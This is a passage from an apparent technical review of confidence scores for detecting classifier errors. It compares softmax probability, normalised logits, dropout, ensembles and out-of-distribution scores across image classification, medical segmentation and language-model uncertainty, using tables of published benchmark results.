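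$$g(x) = \left(1 + \sum_{k \ne \hat y} \left|\frac{a_k}{a_{\hat y}}\right|^p\right)^{-1/p}$$

Each rival class lowers the score according to the ratio of its centred logit to the winner's, raised to the power $p$. At $p = 5$, a rival at half the winner's value adds 1/32 to the bracket, and one at a tenth adds 1/100,000. Even hundreds of weak rivals therefore have almost no influence on the score.

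Take two predictions by a network with 1,000 classes:

| | Prediction P | Prediction Q |
|---|---|---|
| Highest logit | 8 | 12 |
| Second-highest logit | 0 | 10.8 |
| Each of the other 998 logits | 0 | 0 |
| MSP | 0.749 | 0.765 |
| Normalised score, p = 5 | 1.000 | 0.911 |

The MSP ranks Q slightly higher than P. In P, each of the other 999 classes has a tiny probability, but together they hold a quarter of the total. In Q, a single competing class holds nearly all of the remaining probability. The normalised score ignores the tiny probabilities in P and ranks P first. That is an improvement only if those probabilities are an artefact of training and carry little information about errors.

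In many networks, low-ranked classes together seem to contribute heavily to the softmax sum. Cattelan and Silva found that in an EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked 100th or lower together contributed about twice as much as the runner-up. After they normalised the logits, those classes contributed only about 2% as much as the runner-up.

Lowering the softmax temperature also makes classes with small logits count for less, and it is closely related to p-norm normalisation. The MSP at temperature $T$ ranks predictions exactly as an uncentred p-norm score with $p = 1/T$ would if each logit $z_k$ were first replaced by $e^{z_k}$. Normalisation leaves out this exponential step. According to Cattelan and Silva, that lets it discard the smallest logits without also suppressing moderately large ones, whereas a very low temperature would suppress both.

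### How much of the difference disappears

To compare networks of different accuracy, Cattelan and Silva rescaled AURC so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 a random one:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC of a perfect ranking}}{\text{error rate} - \text{AURC of a perfect ranking}}$$

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalisation reduced this by 62%, from 0.440 to 0.169, the largest reduction they highlight. With normalisation, the network accepts 55.3% of images at a 2% error rate, compared with 61.9% for the best-ranking transformer, ViT-L/16-384.

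Selected networks show how the differences shrink. "No gain" means that the MSP was already at least about as good as the normalised score.

| Network | Accuracy | Failure AUROC, MSP | Failure AUROC, normalised logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6% | 77.3% | 87.4% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 81.6% | 79.2% | 87.5% |
| MnasNet 1.3 | 76.5% | 79.4% | 86.6% |
| MnasNet 1.0 | 73.5% | 86.7% | No gain |
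| ConvNeXt-Base | 84.1% | 82.4% | 87.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.2% | 81.7% | 85.9% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 86.6% | No gain |
| ViT-B/32, Torchvision recipe | 76.0% | 85.6% | 87.4% |
| ViT-B/32, SAM recipe | 73.7% | 87.5% | No gain |
| ViT-L/16-384 | 87.1% | 88.5% | No gain |

EfficientNet-V2-XL and ViT-L/16-384 are the two extremes of Galil and colleagues' survey. EfficientNet-V2-XL is 11.2 points behind with the MSP, but only 1.1 points behind after normalisation. Although the two MnasNets differ mainly in width, they are seven points apart with the MSP. That gap nearly disappears when normalisation is applied to the wider one.

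The two ViT-B/32 transformers have the same architecture, but their training recipes are on different sides of the recipe table. The SAM network's MSP ranking is 1.9 points better than the Torchvision network's, and normalisation nearly removes that gap. At least for this pair, the better recipe's unexplained advantage came mostly from the softmax score. The Torchvision network's logits contained nearly as much information about its errors, and it was also 2.3 points more accurate.

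Normalisation brought a considerable gain on 58 of the 84 classifiers. Afterwards, the rank correlation between accuracy and AURC was very close to 1. Some of that correlation arises because AURC depends on accuracy, but Cattelan and Silva found the same pattern for coverage at a high accuracy target, where networks such as EfficientNet-V2-XL had previously done badly despite being accurate. The apparent trade-off between accuracy and error detection had largely disappeared.

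The method needs a small set of labelled images. Cattelan and Silva used up to 5,000 to choose among whole-number values of $p$ from 0 to 10, and found that fewer than 500 gave nearly the best result on ImageNet. Fixing $p$ at 5 for every network kept about 99% of the average gain, provided that the MSP was still used for networks where normalisation didn't help. Labels are still needed to check whether it helps, because normalisation lowered VGG-16's failure AUROC from 86.6% to 85.5%.

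The gap between the two highest logits is an even simpler score and needs no tuning. It raised EfficientNet-V2-XL to 86.0% but lowered VGG-16 to 84.8%. A temperature chosen the usual way, to make the probabilities more accurate, raised EfficientNet-V2-XL only to 81.1%, while one chosen by AURC raised it to 86.1%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from tuning for AURC rather than for accurate probabilities.

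Networks that gave very high probabilities to many images tended to rank their errors well, although Cattelan and Silva had expected overconfidence to cause bad rankings. Networks with a flatter spread of confidence gained most from the repair. Cattelan and Silva suspect that bad rankings come from training methods that soften the labels, including label smoothing and mixup, but they did not retrain networks to test this. Another possible reason is that developers now choose training settings for accuracy, with little concern for the quality of the probabilities.

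The problem also occurs outside ImageNet. Cattelan and Silva fine-tuned EfficientNet-V2-XL on photographs of cat and dog breeds using the ordinary loss, and normalisation still brought a considerable improvement. Normalisation also gave the best results for a VGG-19 on CIFAR-100.

### A transformer against convolutional networks

Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, FD-Shifts, compares a vision transformer with convolutional networks on six datasets. With the MSP, the transformer had the lower (better) AURC on five, often by a wide margin. On CIFAR-100, replacing the convolutional network with the transformer cut AURC × 1,000 from 70.2 to 14.2, whereas adding dropout sampling to the convolutional network cut it only to 67.0.

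Almost all of the improvement in AUGRC comes from accuracy. AUGRC depends only on accuracy and failure AUROC, and the last column below shows how far it would have fallen if only accuracy had changed.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy with the transformer (points) | Change in failure AUROC (points) | Share of AUGRC improvement due to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS | +5.2 | +0.5 | 98% |
| CAMELYON | +5.6 | +8.9 | 95% |
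| CIFAR-100 | +16.5 | +2.9 | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | +4.5 | +1.2 | 97% |
| SVHN | +1.6 | −2.7 | All of it |
| iWildCam | −3.4 | −2.6 | AUGRC got worse |

The transformer's ranking quality is much higher than the convolutional network's on the CAMELYON tissue images, but on five other datasets the differences are small or moderate and go in both directions. Jaeger and colleagues' description of the two kinds of classifier as "on par" is therefore fair for those five datasets but not for CAMELYON. Even on CAMELYON, the transformer helps mainly by making far fewer errors. Only 0.4% of its answers are wrong, compared with 6.0% for the convolutional network.

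These results can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training either. The transformer had been pretrained on ImageNet and received images enlarged to 384 × 384 pixels. The convolutional networks were fairly small, and Jaeger and colleagues warn that they don't represent the best of their kind. The comparison is especially uneven on BREEDS, a dataset of ImageNet photographs. Its ordinary test set comes from the ImageNet training images, so the transformer had probably seen those test images during pretraining.

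More recent results suggest a modest difference between more similar networks. In Kalita and Singh's 2026 tests on frozen pretrained networks, the MSP's average failure AUROC was 1.5 points higher for vision transformers than for convolutional networks. The two averages come from different numbers of runs, so the gap may partly reflect the mix of datasets.

### How far the claim survives

The choice of pretrained network clearly matters more than dropout sampling for someone who ranks predictions by MSP. This evidence doesn't cover deep ensembles, which neither Galil and colleagues nor Cattelan and Silva tested. Ensembles improve both accuracy and the ranking in some benchmarks, so they might compare better with a change of network than dropout does.

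The claim is much harder to defend for architecture than for training. Networks with the same architecture can differ by several points of failure AUROC after different training, and no comparison here varies the architecture while keeping the training, data and accuracy fixed. Architecture still matters indirectly, because some designs reach higher accuracy, which has a large effect on how many errors go undetected. VGG-16 and ViT-L/16-384 both rank their errors well with the MSP, but AURC × 1,000 is 88.8 for VGG-16 and 26.4 for ViT-L/16-384.

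For networks whose confidence scores rank errors badly, the choice of score matters about as much as the choice of network. Normalising the logits raised EfficientNet-V2-XL's failure AUROC by ten points with the same weights and a single pass per image, a larger gain than dropout sampling achieved on ordinary test images in any of these benchmarks. An engineer can therefore start with the most accurate network available, compare the MSP with the normalised score on a few hundred labelled images, and keep whichever ranks the errors better. Both surveys cover networks from 2023 or earlier, so it is unclear how many of today's pretrained vision models need normalisation.

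## Does softmax confidence still compete when the test data change?

Most of the results so far come from test images that resemble the training images. When the images change but still belong to the trained classes, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) generally ranks errors nearly as well as the best scores. Other scores can beat it on images that belong to none of the trained classes. Whichever score a system uses, errors tend to become much more common when the data change, and a rejection threshold chosen on the old data can let too many of them through.

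### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Jaeger and colleagues distinguish covariate shift from new-class shift. A covariate shift changes the images but leaves the correct answer among the trained classes, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. A new-class shift adds images from outside the trained classes, so every answer is wrong. Their example is a classifier that tells apes from bears. Photographs of a kind of ape missing from the training data are a covariate shift, while those of meerkats or house numbers are a new-class shift.

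Spotting unfamiliar images is the same as spotting errors only when the unfamiliar images come from new classes. Otherwise, a classifier may correctly recognise an unfamiliar image of an ape and mistake an ordinary bear for an ape. A detector that flags the ape and accepts the bear has spotted the unfamiliar image, but it has rejected a correct prediction and accepted an error. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated error detection and out-of-distribution detection as separate problems in 2016. Yet the usual tests of out-of-distribution detectors penalise a score for giving low confidence to a familiar image that the classifier got wrong.

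### Corruptions, new hospitals and unseen subclasses

FD-Shifts, the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, tests classifiers under several covariate shifts. It applies 15 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. It also includes images from new hospitals or camera locations, and subclasses missing from training, such as an unseen kind of animal within a known group. These are the AURCs × 1,000 for the convolutional networks (lower is better).

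| Test data | MSP | Dropout average | Maximum logit | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 94.0 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 312 | 290 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | 230 | 217 | 233 | 232 |
| BREEDS, unseen subclasses | 175 | 173 | 188 | 176 |
| iWildCam, new locations | 69.5 | 65.9 | 87.8 | 144 |
| CAMELYON, new hospitals | 143 | 151 | 143 | 132 |

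The dropout average does best on five of the six, and the maximum logit never beats the MSP. On CIFAR-10, both softmax scores come from networks trained with dropout, so sampling itself probably explains the 12% reduction in AURC. But the shift matters far more than the choice of score. On BREEDS, the MSP's AURC rises from 8.19 on ordinary test images to 175 on unseen subclasses, where no score in the table has an AURC below 173.

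An advantage on familiar data can also reverse. Deep Gamblers training with averaged softmax confidence did much better than the MSP on ordinary CAMELYON images, but on images from new hospitals its AURC was 273, nearly twice the MSP's 143.

With the vision transformer, the dropout average is worse than the MSP on every covariate shift in the next table. So is the Mahalanobis score, which is based on internal features.

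| Test data | MSP | Dropout average | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.77 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | 70.0 | 76.3 | 158 |
| BREEDS, unseen subclasses | 105 | 108 | 159 |
| iWildCam, new locations | 70.6 | 145 | 170 |
| CAMELYON, new hospitals | 62.5 | 304 | 95.1 |

The CAMELYON result is striking because the dropout average was slightly better on images from the original hospitals, at 0.05 against 0.09. A random ranking has an AURC equal to the error rate, so an AURC × 1,000 of 304 means the classifier got at least 30% of the new images wrong, unless its ranking was worse than random. Much of the rise in AURC therefore comes from the classifier making more errors.

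It is less clear that sampling caused the damage, because Jaeger and colleagues tuned the training separately for each score on familiar validation images. On CAMELYON, the dropout version had three times the learning rate of the MSP version, which they trained without dropout. The settings also differ on CIFAR-10, BREEDS and iWildCam. The CIFAR-100 row is the only one where both versions had the same learning rate and dropout during training, and there sampling raised AURC by 9%. A dropout system chosen on old data may therefore not be safe at a new hospital, but these results don't show how much of the damage comes from sampling.

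### Images from classes the network never saw

Researchers proposed both the maximum logit and the Mahalanobis score for finding foreign images. The Mahalanobis score uses the vector of internal features $h$, the average feature vector $\mu_k$ of each training class, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$g(x) = -\min_k\,(h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k)$$

An image scores low if its features are far from every class average, even if the classifier gives one class a probability near 1.

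For new-class shifts, FD-Shifts mixes foreign images with only the familiar images that the classifier got right, and counts every foreign image as a failure. With so many failures, even a perfect ranking has a high AURC. The second column below gives an estimate of the lowest possible AURC for the convolutional network, based on its accuracy and the sizes of the test sets.

| Training data → foreign images | Perfect ranking, convolutional network | MSP / maximum logit, convolutional network | MSP / Mahalanobis, transformer |
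|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 48 | 55.1 / 52.2 | 52.7 / 48.8 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 409 | 429 / 421 | 404 / 410 |
| CIFAR-10 → TinyImageNet | 184 | 198 / 191 | 208 / 185 |
| CIFAR-100 → TinyImageNet | 230 | 321 / 270 | 255 / 222 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 468 | 533 / 544 | 456 / 470 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 230 | 312 / 318 | 238 / 219 |

When the CIFAR-10 network receives house numbers from SVHN, the maximum logit lowers AURC only from 429 to 421, but this is roughly 40% of the possible improvement because no ranking could get below about 409.

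However, the Mahalanobis score does worse than the MSP when either CIFAR transformer receives house numbers, which are among the most foreign images in this benchmark. Jaeger and colleagues write that scores designed for foreign images lose their lead on closely related new classes, except for the Mahalanobis score on SVHN. But in their table, the Mahalanobis score also beats every other transformer score when the CIFAR-100 network receives CIFAR-10 images, which they count as closely related.

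A larger comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), supports the broad pattern. It ranked 22 scores by AURC and AUGRC on four datasets of small images. It grouped the out-of-distribution datasets as near, middle or far by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space, and looked for the scores statistically tied with the best.

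Scores based on the class probabilities, including the MSP, were best at detecting errors on familiar images for both convolutional networks and transformers. For foreign images, the best scores depended on the network and on how far the images were from the training data. With convolutional networks, the maximum logit and the closely related energy score did best on near datasets, and scores that use the geometry of the internal features became more competitive as the distance grew. With transformers, the best scores were often those that measure how badly a compressed description of the training features fits the new image.

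No rival score was best everywhere, so choosing one requires some idea of which out-of-distribution images the network will see. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to remove that requirement by using only the geometry of the trained network to predict a shortlist of scores that would perform well. This worked when they moved from one convolutional design to another, but on transformers and ImageNet networks the shortlist was about as good as a random one of the same size. They did not test dropout sampling.

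### What the foreign-image detectors respond to

Images of new classes often come from a different source and differ in style, so a detector may be responding to the style rather than the new object. To separate the two, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024, *ImageNet-OOD*) took 31,807 images of 637 new classes from the same larger collection as the ImageNet training images. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person could tell apart from the trained ones, then six more hours removing mislabelled images.

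The experiments covered nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. OpenImage-O in the table is an older set of out-of-distribution images from a different source. In the failure-detection column, errors on in-distribution images also count as failures.

| Score | Foreign images, OpenImage-O (AUROC, %) | Foreign images, ImageNet-OOD (AUROC, %) | All failures, ImageNet-OOD (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
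| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 65.9 |

ViM combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the network's internal features are. It beat the MSP by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O, but the lead disappeared when the foreign images came from the same source as the training images. The maximum logit kept a lead of only 0.7 points and was 2.8 points worse than the MSP at detecting all failures.

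Yang and colleagues traced this reversal to the familiar images. The maximum logit and the MSP ranked the foreign images almost identically, but the maximum logit ranked misclassified familiar images higher than the MSP did. This helps separate familiar from foreign images but makes the classifier's errors harder to detect.

One photograph of an ostrich shows how easily the style of an image affects these scores. The classifier recognised it with about 100% confidence, and was still right with 98% confidence after Yang and colleagues zoomed in. The zoomed photograph still ranked above 95.3% of the foreign images by MSP, but its ViM ranking fell from above 99% of them to above 61.6%.

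They also ran the detectors on networks with random, untrained weights. These networks have not learned from any images, so the AUROC should be 50%. The detectors still tended to score blurred photographs as out-of-distribution and noisy ones as in-distribution, whereas the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD images stayed near 50%. Part of the detectors' response to covariate shift therefore does not depend on what a network has learned.

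### Adding a second score to softmax

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, try to catch more foreign images without losing the MSP's ranking of errors. Their method, SIRC, combines the MSP, $S_1$, with a second score, $S_2$, that is lower on foreign images:

$$C = -(1 - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right)$$

They set $a$ to three standard deviations below the average $S_2$ on familiar images and $b$ to one over the standard deviation. The bracket multiplies the remaining doubt, $1 - S_1$. For an image with an average $S_2$, the multiplier is 1.05, so familiar images keep nearly the same order as under the MSP. The multiplier is 2 at three standard deviations below the average and about 21 at six. An image with an MSP of 0.98 and an $S_2$ six standard deviations below the average therefore ranks the same as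 an image with an MSP of about 0.60 and an average $S_2$.

If softmax rounds the MSP to exactly 1, the doubt in the formula is zero and the second score has no effect. Very confident networks therefore need enough numerical precision to avoid this rounding.

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes, using nine sets of foreign images. SIRC's second score here is the residual, which measures how far the internal features lie outside the main directions found in the training data. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The results below are averages over five training runs of a ResNet-50.

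| Score | AUROC, correct against wrong familiar images (%) | AUROC, correct familiar against foreign images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Residual alone | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Energy | 82.1 | 92.1 |
| ViM | 80.6 | 92.3 |
| SIRC, MSP and residual | Within 0.2 of the MSP | 92.6 |

Energy's AUROC is one point higher than the MSP's on foreign images but eight points lower on errors. When a system has to reject both, the overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of foreign images and errors. At this network's 19% error rate, energy would overtake the MSP only if the system received about 1,500 foreign images for every 1,000 familiar ones.

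SIRC avoids this trade-off, but its gains are modest on average and vary with the test data. On images of random noise, it raised the AUROC from 89.3% to 98.2%. On new classes similar to those in the training data, it made no difference. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual was worse than guessing, yet SIRC lost only 0.2 points.

*Know When to Abstain* (2025) derives its scores from likelihood ratios and reports that they give the best risk-coverage curves for two large pretrained models, CLIP and EVA. It also tests an ordinary ResNet-50 under covariate shift and attributes the gains to the scores rather than to large-scale pretraining. Like SIRC, these scores need no Bayesian sampling.

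### Where dropout and consistency checks gain

Dropout does help with unseen classes in the companion to the large ImageNet survey, *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023). The paper measures the difficulty of new classes separately for each network, using the network's average confidence on each class to build 11 tests of rising difficulty. The hardest classes include the viceroy butterfly, which all 525 networks mistook for a monarch more than half the time.

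Galil and colleagues found that averaging 30 dropout passes detected the new classes better than the MSP, especially on the easier tests. But they ranked the dropout predictions by entropy, and the entropy of a single ordinary pass gave most of the same benefit. Dropout was only slightly better than single-pass entropy at most difficulty levels. Their other survey found that dropout with entropy made errors on familiar images harder to detect, so the choice depends on whether unseen classes or ordinary mistakes are the greater concern.

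The results here also depended on the network. The maximum logit did worse than the MSP for most networks but much better for vision transformers, including the best one in the study. More accurate networks tended to detect new classes better, with a rank correlation of 0.65. But *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that higher accuracy did not guarantee better detection of foreign images when results were averaged over 21 detectors. It tested 56 differently trained versions of one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and four vision transformers.

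Consistency checks, which test whether a prediction survives small changes to the image, were redundant on clean data but helped in two settings where the confidence was misleading. Kalita and Singh found that the checks beat the logit margin on CIFAR-10 images corrupted by noise, and that the gain grew with the MSP's overconfidence. This gain did not carry over to types of corruption that they had not used to fit the method. They also tested images with tiny changes designed to fool the network. Consistency separated these attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. The MSP's AUROC was 0.37, which means that attacked images usually had higher confidence than clean ones. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but the attack then succeeds much less often.

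### Does an old rejection threshold hold on new data?

A working system needs a threshold as well as a good ranking on new data, and that threshold is usually set on old data. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) tests such a threshold on photographs of the retina. It sets the threshold for 95% accuracy on validation images, using the averaged probabilities of several networks, and applies it unchanged to two other datasets. The last two columns are derived from the reported figures.

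| Test data | Accuracy on all images | Share accepted | Accuracy on accepted images | Share of errors rejected | Share of correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 90.9% | 88% | 94.7% | 49% | 8% |
| JSIEC | 77.3% | 67% | 85.0% | 56% | 26% |
| RFMiD | 57.5% | 59% | 66.5% | 53% | 32% |

The threshold rejects about half of the errors on all three datasets. It misses the target on the two new datasets because the model makes far more errors on them. It also rejects three to four times as large a share of the correct answers there as on the original dataset. The new datasets were part of an open-set test, which normally includes conditions outside the classes the model was trained on, so new scanners or patients may not explain the whole drop.

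Chest X-rays show the same gap between ranking and thresholds. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on images from one American hospital and tested them on images from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network reports a finding, such as an enlarged heart, if the logit for that finding exceeds a threshold set at the first hospital.

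The confidence score was the distance between the logit and that threshold. It was the best single score for spotting false alarms in five of six combinations of network and site, though its failure AUROC in those five was only 0.65 to 0.69. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of one network's reported findings that were farthest from the threshold cut the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%.

The diagnostic thresholds transferred much less well. At Stanford, that network's sensitivity to fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to 0.8%, although its AUROC for ranking patients by that condition stayed above 0.82. These thresholds determine the diagnosis, not whether to withhold it, but a rejection threshold set on the same outputs could fail in the same way.

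More elaborate error detectors can depend just as much on the original data. Chapagai and colleagues combined confidence with a measure of how much the network's attention fell on the chest. At the first hospital, predictions with more attention on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to rate them as less reliable. In Hanoi such predictions were less often wrong, and adding the measure worsened AURC from 0.415 to 0.427.

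Scores intended to capture epistemic uncertainty aren't automatically safer. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trained ensembles on medical images from three centres, tested them on images from two others with different scanners, and rejected cases in order of epistemic uncertainty. The paper's own method did best, but one rival ensemble's accuracy on the remaining cases fell as more were rejected, because its score removed correct predictions at a higher rate than wrong ones.

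Statistical guarantees for a threshold assume that the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, so they don't solve this problem. Rabanser and Papernot recommend testing for a shift, giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new data, or adapting the network. If the new hospital can label some of its own cases, it can also use them to check the error rate among accepted predictions and set a new threshold.

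## Does the result hold for image segmentation and language models?

In image segmentation, scores that compare several predictions detect failures clearly better than the usual softmax baseline. In language models, the probability of a single answer works well when answers are short, but scores that compare several sampled answers work better on longer texts.

### One confidence score for a whole outline

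A segmentation network assigns a class, such as "tumour" or "healthy tissue", to every pixel of an image, so each pixel has its own maximum softmax probability (MSP). But a clinic that uses the predicted tumour outline to plan radiotherapy has to accept or correct the outline as a whole, so it needs one score per image.

An outline can also be partly right. The Dice score measures how well the predicted region $P$ overlaps with the true region $T$:

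$$\text{Dice}(P, T) = \frac{2\,|P \cap T|}{|P| + |T|}$$

It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that do not overlap.

The simplest way to get one uncertainty score for an image is to average over all its pixels, but that average depends heavily on the size of the object. Predictions are often uncertain along boundaries, and large objects have long boundaries. Suppose a network outlines a large organ well in an image of 10,000 pixels, with an entropy of 0.6 at 250 boundary pixels. In another image of the same size, it gives nearly equal probabilities to "tumour" and "not tumour" across a patch of 100 pixels, with an entropy of 0.69 at each. If every other pixel has zero entropy, the averages are 0.015 for the first image and 0.007 for the second, so the good outline gets about twice the uncertainty score of the doubtful one.

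Comparing whole outlines avoids this problem. If two networks each mark 4,000 pixels as organ and agree on 3,900 of them, the Dice score between their outlines is 0.975. If they mark 100 and 60 pixels as tumour and agree on only 20, it is 0.25. The pairwise Dice score averages this score over all pairs of outlines from an ensemble or a set of dropout passes, and it does not require the true outline.

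### Pairwise Dice against averaged entropy

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) tested these scores on five collections of 3D scans and a set of low-resolution 2D brain images. The 3D collections had between 26 training scans (prostate) and 367 (kidney tumours). Most of the test sets included scans from new hospitals or scanners, or a higher share of a tumour type that was rare in training. Only the kidney set had no deliberate shift between training and test data.

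All the networks were U-Nets, a common segmentation design, and were trained with dropout. The dropout method used ten passes (five on the kidney scans), and the ensemble had five networks. Each pixel's uncertainty was its predictive entropy. With two classes, this ranks individual pixels the same way as the MSP. The risk of accepting an outline was one minus its Dice score, so AURC is the average of this risk over all coverages. These are the results on the 3D scans, averaged over five training runs (lower is better).

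| Network and score | Brain tumours | COVID-19 lung lesions | Heart | Kidney tumours | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, average entropy | 0.201 | 0.365 | 0.148 | 0.161 | 0.273 |
| Dropout, average entropy | 0.201 | 0.363 | 0.147 | 0.158 | 0.266 |
| Ensemble, average entropy | 0.166 | 0.331 | 0.138 | 0.143 | 0.234 |
| Single network, best of eight scores | 0.115 | 0.263 | 0.129 | 0.098 | 0.269 |
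| Dropout, pairwise Dice | 0.113 | 0.251 | 0.128 | 0.089 | 0.248 |
| Ensemble, pairwise Dice | 0.105 | 0.240 | 0.118 | 0.084 | 0.230 |

Dropout sampling with average entropy lowers AURC by at most 0.007. Computing pairwise Dice from the same passes instead lowers it by a further 0.018 to 0.112. The ensemble with pairwise Dice is best on all five datasets, including the kidney scans, so its advantage isn't limited to new hospitals. The ranking of the methods changed little when Zenk and colleagues measured errors by the distance between boundaries instead of by overlap.

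Average entropy understates how well a single network can do. The best of eight single-network scores on each dataset, shown in the fourth row, is always within 0.021 of dropout with pairwise Dice. But nobody could have known in advance which score to pick. A network trained to predict the Dice score was the best of the eight on brain and kidney tumours, yet it did worse than average entropy on the prostate. Two scores that used regression forests to combine features of the entropy map did even worse there, at 0.388 and 0.409, possibly because there were few training scans. Pairwise Dice needs no such training and was reliable on every dataset.

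This reversal of the classification result is consistent with Chow's rule, which is to reject the cases with the highest expected loss. The MSP estimates that loss when an answer is either right or wrong. If the true outline resembles another draw from the ensemble, pairwise Dice estimates the expected overlap, whereas average entropy does not. The benchmark omits the closest single-network equivalent, an expected Dice score computed from one softmax map, so it doesn't show whether segmentation needs several predictions or just a softmax score suited to the task.

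Pairwise Dice fails when all the networks in an ensemble make the same mistake. On one kidney scan, the networks all marked the same tissue outside the kidneys, so their agreement was high and the score missed the error.

### From class probabilities to sequence probabilities

A language model acts as a classifier each time it generates a token (a word or part of a word), using softmax to give a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability of that letter is the MSP.

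Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, tested this score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects. It ranked first for Stable LM 2 12B and second for Mistral 7B. Methods that sample several answers did much worse. Sampling an answer letter several times only roughly estimates the probabilities that softmax gives exactly.

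Free text has no fixed list of classes. The usual replacement for the MSP is the probability of the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, which is the product of the probabilities of its $L$ tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}, x)$$

Each token probability in the product is below 1, so longer answers tend to get lower scores. Three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a score of 0.73, and twelve give 0.28. Averaging the log-probabilities over tokens removes this direct effect of length.

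Paraphrase distorts sequence probability in a different way. Suppose a model is certain that the answer to one question is Paris but divides its probability equally among four ways of saying so, so each wording has a probability of 0.25. On another question, the model gives one name a probability of 0.6 and another name 0.4. Sequence probability ranks the 0.6 answer above Paris, although the model's own probabilities imply a 40% chance that the 0.6 answer is wrong.

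Semantic entropy corrects for paraphrase by sampling several answers, using a second model to group those that imply each other, and computing the entropy over the groups. In the example, the four wordings about Paris form one group with an entropy of 0, while the two names have an entropy of 0.67.

Like the Bayesian scores for classifiers, semantic entropy needs several outputs, but these all come from a single set of weights. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) therefore classes both semantic entropy and sequence probability as aleatoric. An epistemic score would require averaging over other plausible settings of billions of weights. The comparisons that follow therefore test whether sampling several answers helps, but not whether sampling several networks would.

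### One answer against ten

Aichberger and colleagues give a theoretical reason to use a single answer. If the loss is simply whether the chosen sequence is right or wrong, the matching uncertainty score is one minus the probability of the most likely sequence. Finding that sequence exactly is impractical, so they approximate it by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. Their score is the negative log-probability of the result:

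$$-\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \max_{y_l}\, p(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}, x)$$

They tested it on trivia questions, Google search questions and simple maths problems, using pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B. The strongest competing method overall was discrete semantic entropy, which groups ten sampled answers by meaning and uses the number of answers in each group, ignoring their probabilities. The table shows failure AUROCs averaged over the six models.

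| Answers and grading | Single greedy answer | Discrete semantic entropy, ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, graded by word overlap | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Short phrases, graded by a language model | 0.720 | 0.709 |
| Full sentences, graded by a language model | 0.617 | 0.606 |

Across all 18 combinations of model and task, the single answer averaged 0.721 and discrete semantic entropy 0.707. But on full sentences, the single answer beat the best sampling method for only three of the six models. It also lost on all three tasks with the instruction-trained 70-billion-parameter Llama, the model closest to a commercial assistant. Semantic entropy may therefore be a better choice for such systems than the average suggests, though this evidence comes from only one model.

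The theory also has a gap because it deals with the exact wording of an answer, while users care whether the meaning is right. The closer equivalent of the MSP is the total probability of all wordings with the same meaning. Aichberger and colleagues define this score but do not test it, since estimating it would again require sampling.

Three papers from 2026 give mixed results on whether sequence probability outperforms semantic entropy in language models. In *From Signals to Transfer*, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.754 for Llama 3.1 8B on biographical questions, compared with 0.692 for semantic entropy. On eight question sets from outside that distribution, the averages were closer, at 0.646 and 0.634. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* used the older Llama 2 13B and found sequence probability ahead on all four tasks, with AUROCs of 0.59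 to 0.76, compared with 0.48 to 0.59 for semantic entropy. But in one comparison in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, semantic entropy scored higher, with 0.699 against 0.676 for sequence probability.

### Longer answers favor sampling

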